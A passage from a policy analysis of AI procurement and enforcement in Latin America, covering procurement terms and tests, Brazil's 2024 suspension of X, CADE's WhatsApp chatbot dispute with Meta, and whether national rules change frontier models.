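| Termination | Return and deletion of data; export of logs and instructions; help with the move | The consultant and the cloud company |

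The buyer is in its strongest position during the needs assessment, when it can still decide not to buy. *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda et al., 2026), a study for Colombia's purchasing agency, summarises British guidelines from 2020 on this stage. They advise buyers to check their data first, talk to suppliers early and describe the problem without specifying the solution. Early talks would also show the buyer which demands would leave it with no bidders.

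The evaluation gives the buyer direct evidence of how a system behaves. The regulator could take 500 old complaints that its staff had already classified, remove the names and give every bidder the same set. It could then count how many urgent cases each system missed, including complaints with spelling mistakes or words in Mapudungun, Chile's most widely spoken indigenous language. This doesn't require access to the model's weights. A bidder that did badly could rewrite its instructions to the model or switch to another lab's model, so the trial would mainly affect which model the government uses and have little effect on how labs train their models.

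A system that passed the trial in March may run on a different model by September, so the contract could require 60 days' notice of any model change and a repeat of the trial before the switch. The lab would not have to change anything, but the consultant could promise this only if the cloud company kept the old version available long enough.

A ban on training with government data does affect how a lab trains its models, but it covers only the data the buyer supplies. The largest labs generally make this promise in their business terms already, so the buyer gives up little to obtain it.

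Audits are harder to obtain because a lab will rarely let each customer inspect its model, so the buyer usually has to accept an outside auditor's report. The buyer can still audit the system's work, for example by having staff reread a random sample of low-priority complaints each month.

Buyers can take some of these terms from the model clauses for buying AI that the European Commission published in 2025, which have one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The high-risk version covers risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to Bonilla Prieto and colleagues. A Latin American ministry could copy the clauses without waiting for a statute, but its suppliers would have less reason to accept them than in Europe, where the AI Act already requires much of the same work.

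### Chile withdrew its standard terms

Chile was early to write AI requirements into its tenders. In 2022 its purchasing agency, ChileCompra, issued standard terms for data science and AI projects, which it had written with the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and support from IDB Lab, the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*, the terms contained ethical requirements for suppliers of services such as user profiling, fraud detection and predictive models.

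These terms no longer apply. Universidad de los Andes' *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, an entry in a database of public-sector AI, lists them as mandatory but no longer in force, and links to a ChileCompra resolution that revoked several standard forms. The OECD catalogue records no use of the terms, but this is weak evidence that nobody used them, since the catalogue depends on users to report their experience.

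Chile now relies mainly on guidance, according to *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno* (Guerra, 2026), a report for the Library of Congress. In December 2023, the science ministry sent 309 public bodies Circular 711, which asks them to consider whether AI is the best solution before using it. The circular also recommends that staff keep sensitive personal information out of generative AI tools that their institution has not contracted or developed.

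The Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information, adopted recommendations on automated decision systems in 2024. A later guide, Consejo para la Transparencia (2025), covers what public bodies should publish about these systems, including which services use them, their purpose and the categories of data involved. Neither document is binding, but both can influence a contract because a public body can publish these details only if its supplier provides them.

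Small purchases can avoid tender terms. In June 2025 Chile's tax authority, the Servicio de Impuestos Internos, authorised two ChatGPT and two Gemini subscriptions for six months, at a total cost of about 5,500 dollars (*Resolución Exenta SII N° 3303*, 2025). Officials calculated that a tender would take 73 hours of staff time, worth almost as much as the Gemini subscriptions, so they used an exemption for contracts of up to 100 UTM (about 7,000 dollars). Neither supplier was in the state's supplier register, so staff opened accounts on the companies' websites and paid with an institutional credit card.

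The tax authority had first used the free versions, and it cited their weaker security and control over data as a reason to pay. But it bought ChatGPT Pro, a plan for individuals. OpenAI's usual terms let it train on conversations from individual plans unless the user opts out, while its business plans exclude such training by default. A standing agreement between ChileCompra and the labs or their resellers could settle terms like these once for every public body. The tax authority looked for the service in the state's catalogue of such agreements but did not find it.

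### Colombia requires clauses but has not finished its guidance

Colombia requires public bodies to put clauses on transparency and good development practice in every contract to design, buy or use an algorithmic system. The requirement is in Article 23 of Joint Directive 007, a binding instruction that the Procuraduría, which disciplines officials, and the national ombudsman issued in September 2025. They issued it after the Constitutional Court ordered standards for algorithmic transparency in a case about the government's Covid app. Public bodies had until about 30 March 2026 to comply.

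The directive binds public bodies and any supplier that signs a contract with them. Each body must publish the name, purpose and status of its system, the types of data it uses, who developed it and how people can object. For high-risk uses, such as allocating benefits, it must also publish the decision criteria and an impact analysis. Meeting these extra requirements would be difficult with a language model, which gives ministries a good reason to choose a simpler system for benefits.

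The directive does not cover other parts of the purchase, such as how to choose a supplier. CONPES 4144, the national AI policy, assigned that work to the purchasing agency, and Bonilla Prieto and colleagues present their study as preparation for the agency's legal guidelines. They recommend clauses on risk, intellectual property, data, audits and knowledge transfer, and clearer limits on awarding contracts without competition. The new government has since drafted a guide on AI in public contracting. It is unclear whether any contract involving a frontier lab's model already contains the clauses the directive requires.

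### Brazil relies on general purchasing rules

Brazil's federal government buys AI mostly under rules for information technology in general. A 2022 instruction requires federal bodies to carry out a preliminary technical study and manage risks for such purchases. A 2021 instruction from the president's security office requires federal bodies that use cloud services to keep information with restricted access in Brazil. This rule can affect a foreign lab directly, because a ministry that wants to process restricted files with the lab's model needs a version that runs on servers in Brazil, which the lab can provide without changing the weights.

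The best-documented use of AI purchasing guidance in Brazil is by São Paulo's metro. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues describe how it adapted a World Economic Forum toolkit to buy a specialised model that predicts which stretches of track need maintenance. The project included an algorithmic impact assessment and early contact with possible suppliers. The city's Hospital das Clínicas used the same toolkit to prepare its data, which it held in more than 60 systems, before adopting AI. These projects show that the guidance is practical, but a metro has more influence over the maker of a custom model than over a lab with hundreds of millions of users.

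A specific law is still at an early stage. Senator Marcio Bittar filed a bill on AI governance in the public sector on 2 March 2026, and it was awaiting referral to a committee (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 846, de 2026*, 2026). On 1 October, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026) still listed it among pending proposals. Because a senator wrote the bill, it may have the same constitutional defect as PL 2338 if it gives federal agencies new functions. In Sergipe, a small north-eastern state, a state deputy has proposed rules on how the state administration contracts AI (Sobral, *Projeto de Lei*, 2026).

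PL 2338 has clauses favouring national systems. Brazil's purchasing law already allows a price preference of up to 10 per cent for national goods and services, or 20 per cent if they result from innovation in Brazil. A firm in Recife could build a product on an American model and offer it as Brazilian. The definition of "national" would therefore decide whether the preference supported Brazilian models or only Brazilian resellers.

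| Instrument | Does it bind? | Known use in a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chile: standard tender terms, 2022 | Mandatory until ChileCompra revoked them | OECD catalogue records none |
| Chile: Circular 711 and transparency recommendations | No | They guide public bodies and are not contract terms |
| Colombia: Joint Directive 007, article 23 | Yes, on public bodies | Required in every relevant contract; no known example with a frontier lab |
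| Colombia: legal guidelines for buying AI | Not yet final | None |
| Brazil: rules on IT purchases and cloud data | Yes, on federal bodies | Apply to federal IT and cloud contracts generally |
| Brazil: PL 846 and PL 2338 | No, both are bills | None |

### Agreements with the labs

El Salvador has made one of the region's most ambitious agreements with a frontier lab. On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy its chatbot Grok in more than 5,000 public schools over two years, to tutor over a million students. Teachers would also get lesson-planning and grading tools, according to Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan*.

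In return, xAI gets access to a whole school system. President Nayib Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation", and the company expects the project to produce new teaching methods and datasets. The announcement gives no price and does not specify who will own the datasets or whether xAI may train on what children type.

The only announced terms about Grok's behaviour are that the tutor will follow the national curriculum and adjust to each student's pace. xAI could largely achieve both through instructions and product features. The company mentions safety as a focus but names no specific safeguard. Less than three weeks after the announcement, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A contract could have required a school version without image generation, tests in Salvadoran Spanish before launch, and logs that the education ministry could inspect. xAI could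 have agreed to all three without retraining the model.

Brazil's Attorney General's Office took a more limited approach. In June 2024 it announced that it would use OpenAI's models, supplied by Microsoft through its Azure cloud, to sort lawsuits and flag those that needed early action. The office said people would supervise all the work, which is a rule for its own staff and not a requirement on the model. In Chile, the public argument in November 2026 over the government's agreement with OpenAI was about access to data, not the model's behavior.

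### How much bargaining power a purchase brings

Colombia's public spending on AI shows how little money is involved. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues searched the state's contract database for AI-related terms and found 54 contracts from 2020 to 2025, worth 67 billion pesos in total, or about $16 million. OpenAI took in more than that on an average day in 2025, when its revenue was about $13 billion. Only part of the Colombian money can have gone to frontier labs, because the search also covered terms such as data mining and expert systems. But the true total could be higher, because the search may have missed AI features in ordinary office software.

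This small budget is also unevenly spread, with contracts in Bogotá accounting for 79 per cent of the value and those in Antioquia, the department around Medellín, for 15 per cent. A town that wants a chatbot for its residents has almost no bargaining power unless a national agreement covers it.

Governments can also offer AI companies more than money. In September 2025 xAI agreed to sell Grok to US federal agencies for 42 cents per organisation until March 2027, while OpenAI charged them a dollar a year for ChatGPT (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*, 2025). At those prices the companies clearly want something other than immediate revenue, probably users, prestige and later contracts. El Salvador could offer a million students, who are worth far more to a lab than a small ministry's subscription fees. It could have asked for more in return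 before the announcement than it can now.

The United States has also used purchasing to target model behaviour directly. A July 2025 executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A Latin American government could write a similar condition, but a lab that found it burdensome could give up that sale more easily than a US federal one.

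A ministry that buys through a reseller, such as Microsoft or a local distributor, can enforce its terms against that company in a local court, because the company has an office, assets and other public contracts in the country. But a reseller can't retrain the lab's model and can promise only what its own agreement with the lab allows. Large cloud companies also offer models from several labs, so a ministry can reserve the right to change models during the contract, which gives the reseller a reason to press a lab for documentation.

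A government loses bargaining power once its staff depend on a system. Teachers rewrite their lessons around it, and other software comes to rely on it. Chile's Supreme Court listed excessive dependence on private technology suppliers as a risk in its 2025 code of ethics for judges, according to Guerra. A ministry can limit this dependence by keeping its own test cases, instructions and logs in a form that another supplier can use, and by planning how it would switch suppliers before it signs a contract. A regional model that performed well enough could also give the ministry a credible alternative.

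El Salvador's agreement with xAI runs for two years, so the government will probably discuss renewal towards the end of 2027. If the programme reaches its target, a million students will be using Grok by then, and replacing it in the middle of a school year would be difficult.

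## How is an order enforced against a company abroad?

Brazilian authorities enforce orders against foreign companies through people and firms inside Brazil. A subsidiary receives the order, banks freeze money, and network operators cut off the service if nothing else works. The Supreme Court used most of these methods against the social network X in 2024, and X complied after a 39-day block. The same methods would also work against a chatbot with its own app, but less well against a model inside other companies' software. Authorities cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

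### From a letter to a block

An authority usually starts with the mildest measure, although a judge can combine several.

| Step | Legal basis in Brazil | If the company has no office or assets there |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to a subsidiary or representative | Civil Code rules on foreign companies; Law 15.211 for services that minors are likely to use | The authority must write abroad, often through diplomatic or judicial channels |
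| Daily fine | Code of Civil Procedure for courts; competition law for the competition authority, CADE | The debt grows, but nobody in Brazil pays it |
| Freeze on local assets | Code of Civil Procedure; banks act on an electronic order | A court can look for money that local customers owe the company, or turn to an affiliate |
| Order to app stores | A judge's general power to enforce decisions | It still works, because Apple and Google have businesses in Brazil |
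| Block by network operators | The same general power, and the Marco Civil's penalty of suspension | It still works, because the operators are local |

When a company leaves Brazil, the first three measures become weaker but the last two do not, which gives a judge a reason to move to the harshest ones.

The legal basis for blocking is disputable, because the Marco Civil's penalties cover only breaches of its articles on data and privacy. When a company ignores an order to remove accounts, a judge who orders a block has to rely largely on general judicial powers and on the company's duty to have a representative.

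### The suspension of X in 2024

The dispute began when Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, issued orders to suspend accounts that were harassing a federal police officer and publishing photographs of the officer's family, including a child. One account reposted a picture under the title "Wanted", according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The officer had worked on investigations led by Moraes.

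On 7 August Moraes ordered X to block the accounts, and on 16 August he repeated the order with a higher daily fine, as Justice Cristiano Zanin (2024) recounts in his vote. Google and Meta obeyed similar orders. X announced on 17 August that it was closing its Brazilian office, which left it without a legal representative in the country.

A Gazeta do Acre (2024) reports that on 18 August Moraes froze two accounts of X's Brazilian holding company, containing 2,053,209.30 reais and 6.66 reais. On 24 August he also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company, to secure payment of X's fines. Four days later he gave X 24 hours to name a representative. X did not name one, and on 30 August he suspended the network throughout Brazil.

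The Supreme Court (STF, 2024) suspended X until the company had obeyed all the orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Anyone who used a virtual private network (VPN) or a similar tool to evade the block faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about 9,000 dollars) a day. The telecommunications regulator, Anatel, began notifying internet providers the same day, according to Correio Braziliense (2024), and they had to act as soon as they received the notice.

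Moraes had also ordered Apple and Google to put technical obstacles in the way of X's app (Ensegundos.do, 2024) and to remove VPN apps from their stores. He suspended that part of the order within hours, according to his later vote in the case (Moraes, 2024). On 2 September the court's First Panel, five justices including Moraes, unanimously upheld the block.

On 11 September, Moraes ordered the transfer of 18.35 million reais from X's and Starlink's frozen accounts to the treasury and then unfroze the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). About 11 million reais came from Starlink. The money paid the fines up to then, but the dispute continued because X still had to obey the orders and name a representative.

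A week later X briefly became accessible again after it moved its traffic to Cloudflare, a network company. Many unrelated sites share Cloudflare's addresses, so providers could not simply block them. The court fined X another 10 million reais. X also paid a fine of 300,000 reais imposed in the name of its representative, according to A Gazeta do Acre (2024). The fines totaled roughly 28.6 million reais, or 5.2 million dollars.

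Moraes let X return on 8 October, on condition that it fully complied with Brazilian law and the court's decisions. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports that some providers restored access only the next day.

The block probably did more than the fines to change X's position. X kept defying the court after losing millions of reais, and complied only after weeks without its Brazilian users, whom Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) put at 22 million. Suspension had worked before. According to Congresso em Foco, the court suspended the messaging app Telegram in 2022 for lacking a representative, and Telegram returned after naming one.

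### Objections to the suspension

Critics objected most strongly to the fine on users. Reason Foundation's *How Brazil's X ban signals growing control over online free speech* notes that a single day's fine exceeded the average Brazilian's yearly income. Brazil's bar association said it would ask the court to review the fine, and Justice Luiz Fux voted for the block but said it should not reach people who had taken no part in the case. Millions of users had done nothing wrong, and the court could have enforced the block against companies alone, although it could reply that a block is useless if anyone can evade it. It is unclear whether any ordinary user paid the fine.

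The freeze on Starlink is also hard to defend. Starlink had not disobeyed the orders to block accounts, and it had its own customers and investors. Under Brazil's Civil Code, one company does not have to pay another's debts just because they belong to the same group. There must also be abuse, such as mixing the companies' assets, and the affected company normally gets a chance to respond first. Supporters can answer that X had deliberately given up its presence in Brazil and that the same man controlled both companies. Those facts would justify a hearing on abuse, but they are a weaker reason to freeze Starlink's money before one.

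Human Rights Watch found that the suspension harmed the rights of millions of people to take part in public debate and obtain information. It also noted that X had neither obeyed nor appealed the decisions for three weeks. A narrower block would have been technically difficult because connections to X are encrypted. Internet providers can usually see which site a customer visits but not which account or page, so they can only block all of X or none of it.

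A US House Judiciary Committee report alleges more broadly that Brazilian officials, led by Moraes, regularly order platforms to remove content worldwide and often target critics of Brazil's Supreme Court. An order limited to Brazilian users would avoid most of this conflict because it would not restrict speech in the United States.

Some critics also thought that one judge had too much power. Moraes issued the orders, set the fines and ruled on the block, and the harassed officer had worked on his investigations. Zanin answered that the measures enforced decisions the company had systematically disobeyed. The panel's quick and unanimous review also addresses part of the criticism, although a vote by all 11 justices would have addressed it better. Jost and Brito Cruz (2024) describe sharply different views of what the episode meant for sovereignty, the rule of law and free expression.

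### What would carry over to a chatbot

A court could block a chatbot's website and app much as it blocked X. The chatbot's users would probably suffer less than X's did, because they could switch to a rival the same day, whereas people cut off from a social network also lose their contacts and audience. The lab might fear a block more than a social network would, because some users who switched would not come back.

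A similar freeze would work only partly against AI labs. A court that wanted to collect from xAI could again freeze the assets of Musk's other companies, despite the objections. Google and Meta have advertising revenue in Brazil that a court could freeze. To collect from OpenAI or Anthropic, it might have to order banks and resellers to hand over what they owe the lab.

Blocking is much less useful when a business reaches the model through a programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. If a bank in Belo Horizonte uses an American model through Microsoft's cloud, blocking the lab's chatbot would not affect the bank, because its requests go to a different address. Blocking the cloud company's address could cut off hospitals and shops that use it for other purposes, as with X's move to Cloudflare. If the bank runs its software on servers abroad, its requests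 to the model might not pass through Brazilian providers.

The court would do better to order the bank or Microsoft's Brazilian subsidiary to stop using that model. Both have to obey local courts, and the bank could switch to another lab's model. The order would cut the lab's sales without changing how its model behaves.

Models built into other products raise a similar problem. Meta's assistant is part of WhatsApp, and Gemini is part of Google's search engine and Android phones. A judge would hesitate to block WhatsApp over its assistant, so an order to switch off only the assistant is more likely, similar to the ANPD's suspension of Discord's live streams. But only the company can carry out such an order, so the judge again needs a subsidiary or representative who will respond.

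### Models that people have already downloaded

Once a lab has published a model's weights, a court can order it to stop offering the file and ask hosting sites to remove their copies, but this does not affect copies on private computers. Someone in Porto Alegre can run a small image model on a laptop without an internet connection, so there is no account to close and no traffic to block. If they use it to make fake nude images of a neighbour, they can be prosecuted, but the lab cannot add a filter to their copy. Other people may have altered the model to remove its safeguards and published the result.

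Authorities have some leverage over the largest open models because these need several expensive specialised chips. Most people who use them rent access from a cloud company, and a court can order that company to stop. A court cannot control smaller models that fit on a laptop. Rules on published weights therefore have to take effect before release, as the testing and documentation duties in Brazil's PL 2338 would for models with systemic risk. After release, an authority can only punish the lab or make demands about its next model.

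### WhatsApp and the rival chatbots

CADE got a foreign company to act faster than the Supreme Court had, but it did not get everything it ordered. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for WhatsApp's business service that would bar companies whose main product on the service was an AI assistant. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity were among the assistants that would lose access, according to PPC Land. Meta's own assistant would remain. Two smaller companies, Luzia and Zapia, complained to CADE on 21 November.

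According to Commissioner Carlos Jacques Vieira Gomes's *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (2026), Meta said the chatbots were straining its infrastructure, used a category of messages it provided free, and could reach people through their own apps. CADE's investigators replied that WhatsApp had more than 150 million users in Brazil and that a total ban seemed disproportionate while Meta kept offering its own assistant. On 12 January 2026, three days before the terms took effect, they ordered Meta to suspend the ban or pay 250,000 reais (about 45,000 dollars) a day.

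On 16 January Meta reported that it was revising its terms to let the chatbots in. Six days later a federal court suspended CADE's order, which stayed suspended until 3 March, when another ruling found the measure proportionate. CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order the next day. The court review delayed the order by about six weeks, but it came from outside CADE, whereas the Supreme Court reviewed its own order against X.

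Meta then let the chatbots stay for a fee. From 11 March it charged 6.25 US cents for each message a chatbot sent to a Brazilian user, according to Digital Policy Alert. Meta argued that the order had banned excluding chatbots but not charging them, and that its price was commercially reasonable. In April, CADE decided that the fee could shut rivals out just as a ban would, and kept the daily fine running until Meta fully complied.

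The fine was too small, even though the daily amount was already the most that Brazil's competition law allows. At 6.25 cents a message, Meta would recover it once chatbots sent about 720,000 messages a day, which is 0.5% of the number Brazilians sent to ChatGPT each day in 2025. A CADE report raised the same concern in June, according to *Meta's chatbot revenue in Brazil tops CADE fine in WhatsApp API dispute* (Baumert, 2026).

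Users in Brazil were still worse off than Europeans in October. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists Brazil as the only market where the company still charged rival chatbots. They had been able to operate without charge in Italy and the rest of the EU since 13 May, and in Türkiye since 15 October. The EU's power to base antitrust fines on a company's worldwide revenue probably explains much of the difference. In June the European Commission also ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants, according to Jornal Económico's *Comissão Europeia obriga Meta a reabrir WhatsApp a assistentes de IA* (2026).

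CADE's order changed which assistants Brazilians could reach on WhatsApp, and on what terms. It didn't require any change to a model.

### The digital markets bill

The government's digital markets bill, PL 4675/2025, would let CADE impose duties on large platforms before proving an abuse. The Chamber of Deputies passed it on 3 December 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to the Chamber's *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. The bill would create a new superintendence inside CADE to investigate digital markets, and CADE's tribunal would make the final decisions.

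The criteria for choosing companies include annual revenue above 50 billion reais (about 9 billion dollars) worldwide or 5 billion reais in Brazil. OpenAI's 2025 revenue exceeded the worldwide threshold, but revenue alone would not decide whether a company is chosen. At a hearing on 7 December, CADE's acting president, Diogo Thomson, said CADE would set each company's duties after talking with it. He argued that the current tools, which apply after harm has occurred, are too slow for digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Debatedores pedem mudanças em projeto que regula mercados digitais*.

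The bill could help a lab whose chatbot depends on a rival's messaging app or phone system. But deputies rejected an amendment that would have banned companies from charging for access when CADE orders them to open their systems to others. If the Senate also leaves out that ban, Meta could raise its argument about fees again under the new law.

### Capacity in the four countries

Brazil has the strongest enforcement record of the four countries, mainly because of its courts. Its regulators have collected much less. The ANPD's first fine under the data protection law, in 2023, was 14,400 reais (about 2,600 dollars) against a small telemarketing firm. It is unclear how much regulators in any of the four countries have collected from foreign technology companies, since companies can appeal an announced fine for years.

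Colombia's SIC has unusually broad powers for a single agency, including the power to act as a court. In December 2019, it used that power in a dispute between Uber and a taxi company and ordered Uber to stop its service. Uber left at the end of January 2020 and returned about three weeks later with a different contract between drivers and passengers. A higher court overturned the SIC's decision in June 2020.

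Mexico's authorities would find a complete block harder to justify. In 2017 the country's Supreme Court ruled that blocking an entire music site over copyright violations was disproportionate. A court could treat a chatbot differently if its operator had ignored repeated orders, but it would first have to consider narrower measures.

| Country | Who could stop a service or feature | Staffing | Result against a foreign technology company |
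|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Courts; ANPD and CADE within their fields | Government promised the ANPD 200 posts in 2025; the digital markets bill would add a unit at CADE | X paid 28.6 million reais and obeyed in 2024; Meta reopened WhatsApp to rivals in 2026 but still charges them |
| Colombia | SIC; courts | One agency covers data, consumers and competition | Uber changed its contracts in 2020; SIC ordered World to close in 2025 |
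| Chile | Courts; data protection agency from October 2027 | The agency has no council yet | No known order against a chatbot |
| Mexico | Courts; anti-corruption ministry for data processing | One ministry handles data protection and anti-corruption | No known order against a chatbot |

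## Do changes made for one country reach the model itself?

A rule in one Latin American country seldom changes a model that people elsewhere also use. Companies have responded to Brazil, the region's largest market, mostly by changing filters, notices or the availability of a service there. The changes they made worldwide followed pressure from several countries at once. A rule about training could have wider effects, because a lab normally uses the same weights in all its markets, but the lab would then weigh the cost of complying against its worldwide income.

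### When one country's rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term Brussels Effect in 2012 to explain why companies follow European Union rules outside Europe. Her theory has five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those of other countries.
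- The rules protect people who cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies cannot split the product by country without great expense.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied these conditions to the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, and treated the last one as a comparison of costs. A company that has made a compliant product for Europe can sell it everywhere or keep a second version for other countries. Selling one version saves the company from paying for a second production process and a second set of documents. But it must then pay the running costs of compliance, such as human reviewers, in every country, and it may lose customers who prefer the unrestricted product. The rule spreads if the savings exceed the added running costs and lost sales.

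That depends largely on how early in development the version for that country has to separate from the one used elsewhere. A rule that requires different training data may force the company to train a second model, while a rule that requires only a notice that the user is talking to a machine can be met with a line of text. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit its Autopilot driving system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected notices to have little effect abroad. They thought rules on general-purpose models were more likely to spread, especially if companies had to change how they trained the models to comply.

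Later work is more skeptical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument that companies can limit compliance to one country more easily under AI rules than under data protection rules. To comply with the EU's data protection regulation, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI lab, however, can keep the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full risk documentation. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so labs that sign the code will follow them worldwide. Both arguments seem right because they concern different duties, and safety training is harder to limit to one market than documentation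 is.

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) instead describes the AI Act as one approach among several, with regulators adjusting their rules as they learn from one another. On that view, Brazil could influence other countries' laws even if its rules never changed a company's product abroad.

### What a lab can vary by country

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If the company responded to Brazil's ban on chatbots recommending candidates by refusing such questions worldwide, and this reduced its revenue by 0.1%, it would lose about 50 million dollars a year. Refusing them only on connections from Brazil would cost far less, since the company can tell roughly where most users are. The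 same reasoning applies to standing instructions, age checks and product features.

Training a separate model for one country is much more expensive. A Brazilian model would need its own training run, its own servers and its own tests after every update. Fine-tuning a copy of the shared model falls in between, because the lab doesn't have to start again but still has to maintain the copy. A lab would usually prefer to change the shared model for everyone or leave it alone.

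The known cases fit this pattern fairly well.

| Case | Layer that changed | Where it changed | Pressure from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's training on users' posts, 2024 | Training data and privacy notices | For Brazilians' data, though the models serve other countries too | EU regulators had objected to a similar plan |
| Meta's generative AI features, 2024 | Availability | Brazil | None needed; Meta chose to withdraw them |
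| X's suspension, 2024 | Availability | Brazil | None known |
| World's iris scans, 2025 | Data collection | Brazil and Colombia, under separate orders | Not decisive; each authority acted alone |
| Meta's AI characters and teenagers, 2025–26 | Product features, with later training also announced | Worldwide for teenagers' access | US senators and a Reuters investigation |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Output filters and features | Worldwide, according to X, but tests still produced such images | Several countries, including Indonesia |
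| Chatbots' election advice, 2026 | Instructions or filters, if companies complied | Brazil | None known |
| Rival chatbots on WhatsApp, 2026 | Availability and price | Brazil, with different terms in Europe | The EU and Italy acted on the same terms |

Brazil did not obtain a worldwide change by itself in any of these cases. It came closest to changing a model's weights in Meta's case, because models that Meta trained later had to exclude some Brazilians' posts and would be the same in every country. Users outside Brazil would not notice the difference, however. The order protected the people who wrote the posts but did not make the models safer or more accurate.

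Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and three of them did not concern an AI model's behaviour. Outsiders also see mainly the changes that companies announce. A lab might quietly adjust its next model after a letter from the ANPD, and nobody outside the lab could trace the change to Brazil.

### Brazil and Chile against the five conditions

Brazil's AI market has many users but is modest in money terms. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU at at least 15 per cent of the world AI market, partly because that was its share of world output. The same method gives Brazil a little over 2 per cent and Chile about a third of 1 per cent. By number of users, Brazil was one of OpenAI's three largest markets in 2025. A lab would think hard before leaving Brazil, but Chile would have to make compliance cheap to keep labs there.

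Brazil's enforcement capacity is uneven because its courts can act within days but its regulators have few specialists. The law firm Barbieri Advogados estimates in *Brazil's AI Act* that meaningful enforcement of the AI bill might not begin until 2030 or later even if Congress had passed it in 2026. It bases this on the five years between Brazil's data protection law and the first notable sanction under it. Chile's data protection agency has yet to start work.

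Brazil's strictest rules concern what a system produces, such as fake intimate images and voting advice. Labs can meet these rules with filters, so they are the least likely to reach other countries through changes to the model's weights. Schwab and colleagues found the same emphasis in the combined rules they collected from 20 jurisdictions. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concerned uses of AI, 24 concerned a system's capabilities and 13 concerned harmful results. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan accounted for more than half of the prohibitions on uses. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. PL 2338 would at least require some developers to document their tests, while the Chilean government's text would not.

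Brazilian customers cannot easily move, although some use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country, and this makes rules on chatbots easier to enforce. Labs can move training to another country, which is the weak point of the bill's requirement to pay authors. Chilean consumers cannot easily move either, but a lab loses much less by leaving Chile than by leaving Brazil.

The last condition, a product that companies cannot split, depends on which layer the rule affects, not on the country. A Chilean rule on training would therefore be as hard to confine to one country as a Brazilian one, but Chile has less to offer a lab in return for changing the model.

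Small countries more often end up with rules written elsewhere. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that sell to Europe will first follow the AI Act to keep their customers, then lobby their own government to impose the same standards on local competitors. Guatemala could eventually get an AI law this way, but Guatemalans would have no influence over its contents.

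### How a lab can respond

A lab that faces a new national rule will often comply locally, because adding a filter or a notice costs little. Regulators should not treat this as a failure, since a Brazilian rule that protects Brazilians has done its main job even if nothing changes in Mexico.

Complying everywhere makes sense when a second version costs too much or when the difference would embarrass the company. Siegmann and Anderljung note that campaigners have criticised Nestlé for applying lower standards in some developing countries. A lab would similarly have trouble explaining why its image generator refused to undress Brazilian women but not Mexican women. This probably makes rules against obvious abuse more likely to spread than their technical form suggests. Rules against giving voting advice are less likely to spread, since many users abroad would resent the refusals.

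A company can also withhold the feature, as Meta did in Brazil in 2024. Even a market as large as the EU can lose features this way. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) reports that technology firms increasingly hold back services from Europeans and blame EU laws. The company loses some income but gains an argument against the regulation, because users may blame the regulator.

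Finally, a lab can *resist* by appealing, by disputing that the law covers it, or by ignoring the order, as X did at first in 2024. Whether resisting is worthwhile depends on what the authority can take away from the lab.

### What a fine costs, and what a block costs

The maximum fine in PL 2338 would hardly affect a frontier lab's finances. The calculation below uses OpenAI and rests on four assumptions:

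- One dollar buys 5.5 reais, so the limit of 50 million reais is about 9.1 million dollars.
- OpenAI's revenue stays at 50 billion dollars a year.
- Brazil supplies 1, 2 or 4 per cent of that revenue. OpenAI publishes no Brazilian figure. Brazil accounted for just under 4 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude in 2025, and its share of a lab's revenue is probably smaller than its share of use.
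- A block lasts 39 days, as X's did, and stops all Brazilian revenue for that time.

On these assumptions OpenAI takes in about 5.7 million dollars an hour, so the maximum fine would equal about 96 minutes of revenue, or 0.018 per cent of its annual total. Chile's proposed maximum of about 1.4 million dollars would equal 15 minutes of revenue.

| Brazil's share of revenue | Revenue from Brazil in a year | Days of Brazilian revenue that equal the 50 million reais | 2 per cent of Brazilian revenue | Revenue lost in a 39-day block |
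|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $500 million | 6.6 | $10 million | $53 million |
| 2 per cent | $1 billion | 3.3 | $20 million | $107 million |
| 4 per cent | $2 billion | 1.7 | $40 million | $214 million |

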